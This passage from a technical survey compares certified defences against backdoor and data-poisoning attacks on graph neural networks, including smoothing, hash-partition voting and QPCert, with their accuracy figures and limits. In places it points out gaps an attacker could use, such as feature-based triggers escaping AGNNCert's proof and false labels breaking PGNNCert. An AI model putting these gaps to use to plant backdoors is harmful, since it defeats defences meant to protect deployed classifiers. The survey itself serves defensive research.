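A later certificate for whole graphs seems to do much better. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) covers models that several parties train together without sharing their data. The defender divides each test graph into subgraphs, classifies them separately and takes a majority vote. The paper's own attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on almost all of the six datasets, and the certified defence reduced that success rate to zero.

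### From whole graphs to single nodes

Smoothing can also certify node classifiers. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) gives guarantees for node and graph classification when an attacker changes the links. However, triggers for node classifiers usually consist of new nodes, which causes several problems for subsampling.

A trigger that attaches new nodes lengthens the input. Adding three nodes to a 20-node graph raises the number of node pairs from 190 to 253, but the inequality compares two graphs with the same pairs. The defender can make the pairs match by adding isolated dummy nodes to the clean graph beforehand.

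Losing links also harms a node classifier more than a graph classifier, which can still use many other nodes to predict the graph's label. If a sample keeps 10% of links, a node with four neighbours has no links left in about two samples out of three.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, designed a certificate for attached nodes. Each sample deletes every node's links with probability $p_n$ and each remaining link with probability $p_e$. If the attacker adds $\rho$ nodes with at most $\tau$ links each, the probability that a sample has lost all the attacker's links is at least

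$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\big(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n\big)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

The prediction is certain to stay the same if $\tilde p\,(1 + \underline{p_A} - \overline{p_B}) > 1$, where $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower bound on the winning label's probability and $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. This condition can hold only if $\tilde p$ exceeds one half. Against ten new nodes with five links each, a defender who deletes only links must delete more than 98.6% of them. With $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, $\tilde p$ is 0.91, and a lead of about ten percentage points over the runner-up is enough.

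For an attack of this size at test time, 72.9% of test nodes in the citation network Cora-ML had predictions that were both correct and guaranteed, a share called certified accuracy. Without an attack, the defence's best accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary GCN.

Beyond that initial loss, the guarantee lowers accuracy only slightly, probably because the model hardly uses the graph. With the deletion rates in the example, a genuine link survives in only one sample out of 500. An MLP that classifies each node by its own features is immune to attached nodes without any certificate, so Lai and colleagues report only settings that are more accurate than an MLP.

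### Dividing the links instead of sampling them

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, avoid random samples. A hash function, which turns an identifier into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, assigns each link to one of $T$ subgraphs. The GNN classifies the target node in every subgraph, and the majority label wins. Changing one link alters at most one vote. If the winner has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $c_b$, the prediction withstands

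$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

altered votes, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This guarantee is certain, while smoothing leaves a small chance of error because the defender estimates probabilities from samples.

An attached node with many links could still alter many votes. In a second version, Li and Wang split each link into two one-way links and put all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. An attached node can then influence others in only one subgraph, however many links it has, so a three-node trigger can alter at most three votes.

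Both versions had a certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification against 200 changes, and about 60% on graph classification against 10. Adding one of UGBA's triggers takes far fewer changes, because each has at most three nodes and four links.

However, withstanding 200 altered votes requires at least 400 subgraphs. If each link goes into only one subgraph, a node with four neighbours has no links in at least 396 of them, so its own features must decide nearly every vote. Those features appear in every subgraph, so a trigger placed in the features, like those of SPEAR and ABARC, can change every vote. The proof covers only the effect of a node's altered features on other nodes, not on the node itself.

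One trigger can affect many predictions, but these certificates check each node as if the attacker spent the whole budget on it. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) considers an attacker who has to disrupt many nodes with a single set of new nodes at test time. This can yield stronger guarantees for the group, but it doesn't help against a fraudster who wants only one account misclassified.

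### Guarantees for the training data

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply the same division to training. Their method, PGNNCert, divides the training data into $S$ sets of subgraphs, trains a separate model on each set and takes a majority vote. Changing a link alters one set, so it affects at most one model. The majority is safe only if no more than half the models change, so PGNNCert can guarantee a prediction against at most 25 changes with the 50 models used for node classification, and 30 with the 60 used for graph classification.

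With a GCN, the defence lowered accuracy without an attack from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and by at most three points on Pubmed. On the AIDS molecules, accuracy fell from 99% to 88% in one version and 96% in the other. Certified accuracy on whole graphs drops quickly as more links are changed. On a set of protein graphs, it was 74% with no changed links, 52% with five, 26% with ten and zero with 15.

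These limits apply to the whole training set. The Bitcoin attack by Zhang and colleagues, the smallest in their study, changes about two links in each of 22 graphs, or more than 30 in total. PGNNCert also assumes that the training labels are correct. Every model trains with the same labels, so a single wrong label could affect every vote.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, consider PGNNCert's guarantees against changes to links meaningless, because an MLP is more accurate and ignores links, so changing them cannot affect its predictions. On Cora-ML, their MLP was 74% accurate, compared with 68% for PGNNCert before any attack. In the published figures for Pubmed, however, PGNNCert is more accurate, at 83% to 85% compared with 73% for the MLP, so whether the criticism holds there depends on how each group trained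 its models.

They trace the problem to having few labels. Image datasets have enough labels to divide. An earlier method split 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts and guaranteed 50% accuracy against 392 false labels. Splitting Cora-ML's labels into 80 parts leaves about ten per part to cover seven classes, and accuracy falls from 79% to about 40%.

Their method, ST-GPA, fills each part with artificial data before training the final models.

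1. The defender uses a hash function to divide the labels, the links or both into $k$ parts.
2. If labels are scarce, the defender spreads the known ones along the links and keeps the most confident guesses. A GNN trained on these then adds more.
3. If links are scarce, the defender trains a GNN on the part and links nodes that it confidently puts in the same class.
4. The defender trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote.

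The extra data come only from within the same part, so one poisoned label or added link still affects only one vote. Accuracy returned to about 80% when the defender divided only the labels, 76% when they divided only the links, and 67% when they divided both. The method relies on homophily, and the step that adds links is too slow for OGB-arxiv.

Protection against false labels and changed links together is much weaker on small graphs. Cora-ML and similar graphs can be split into only about ten parts, and Gosch and colleagues report hardly any usable guarantee against even one change. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) instead computes the worst effect of false labels on very wide neural networks, but the method can handle graphs only up to the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer.

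Lai and colleagues extend their smoothing to poisoning by training a new model on each random sample, using 1,000 samples instead of 100,000. The better version abstains when the target has lost all its links, and assumes that the attacker at most doubles any existing node's number of links. With one setting on Cora-ML, accuracy without an attack was 78.4%. Certified accuracy was 53% against 10 new nodes, 30% against 30 nodes and 2% against 50.

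| Certificate | What the attacker may change in training | Largest change covered |
|---|---|---|
| Node-aware smoothing | New nodes with up to five links each | About 50 nodes on Cora-ML, with almost no certified accuracy left |
| PGNNCert, 50 models | Links, nodes and other nodes' features | 25 changes |
| ST-GPA, 80 parts | Labels | 40 labels |
| ST-GPA, 800 parts | Links among existing nodes | 400 links |
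| ST-GPA, 200 parts (Pubmed) | Labels and links among existing nodes | 100 changes in total |

None of these certificates covers UGBA's combination of new nodes and false labels. ST-GPA's label guarantee fits the clean-graph attack better, since that attacker changes only labels. It would apply if the target already had the trigger pattern and the number of false labels stayed within the guarantee's limit.

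### A certificate for both stages

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) cover training and test changes together in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They list three earlier certificates against backdoors, none of which applies to node classification. Under their own certificate, QPCert, the attacker may change the features of some training nodes and of the test node, but can alter each feature vector only by a limited amount and cannot change labels or links.

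QPCert relies on the fact that a sufficiently wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier whose training result can be described exactly with equations. The defender can therefore write the poisoning, the training and the change to the test node as one optimisation problem. If the label stays the same in the solver's worst case, the prediction is safe. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and holds with high probability for very wide ones.

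QPCert analyses a single model, so the defender does not have to delete links or divide the data. The drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of labelled nodes. The main tests used two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS with only 20 labelled nodes each.

In backdoor tests where the attacker controlled the test node and a share of the unlabelled nodes, most GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP. GIN and GraphSAGE, which sum neighbours' features in these experiments instead of averaging them, did worst among the GNNs. Gosch and colleagues caution that the certificate may also be less precise for some models than for others.

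QPCert's certificate covers only feature changes much smaller than published triggers such as the 143 words in Xu and colleagues' attack, and it does not cover attached nodes.

PGNNCert might also cover both training and testing if the defender divided the test graph in the same way as the training data. A model's vote could then change only if the attacker had altered its training set or its part of the test graph, so changes at both stages would count towards one limit. For node classification, a test trigger of three nodes would leave 22 changes for poisoning. This is an inference from the voting rule, and the guarantee would still require true labels and a trigger outside the target's own features.

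### Guarantees for edges

None of these certificates covers edge classification or GNN link prediction. The closest result is for a recommender system, which predicts links between users and products. Lai and colleagues applied their smoothing to a recommender that is not a GNN and tested it on MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings. Without an attack, an average of 20.9% of the ten films recommended to each user were correct. The guaranteed share was 8.1% against an attacker who adds three fake users with up to ten ratings each, and 1.8% against an attacker who adds ten fake users.

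A defender could in principle protect link prediction against bridge nodes by dividing the graph's links among subgraphs and taking a vote over the predictions from each. If the defender assigned each link separately, a bridge node's two links would usually fall in different subgraphs, so the two nodes it connects would not gain a shared neighbour in either. But this would also separate the links of genuine shared neighbours.

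If the defender instead kept each node's outgoing links together, one bridge node could alter only one vote. The guarantee would then depend on how clearly the models reject the pair without the trigger. Dot-product scores put unrelated nodes at the usual threshold, so many votes could be close.
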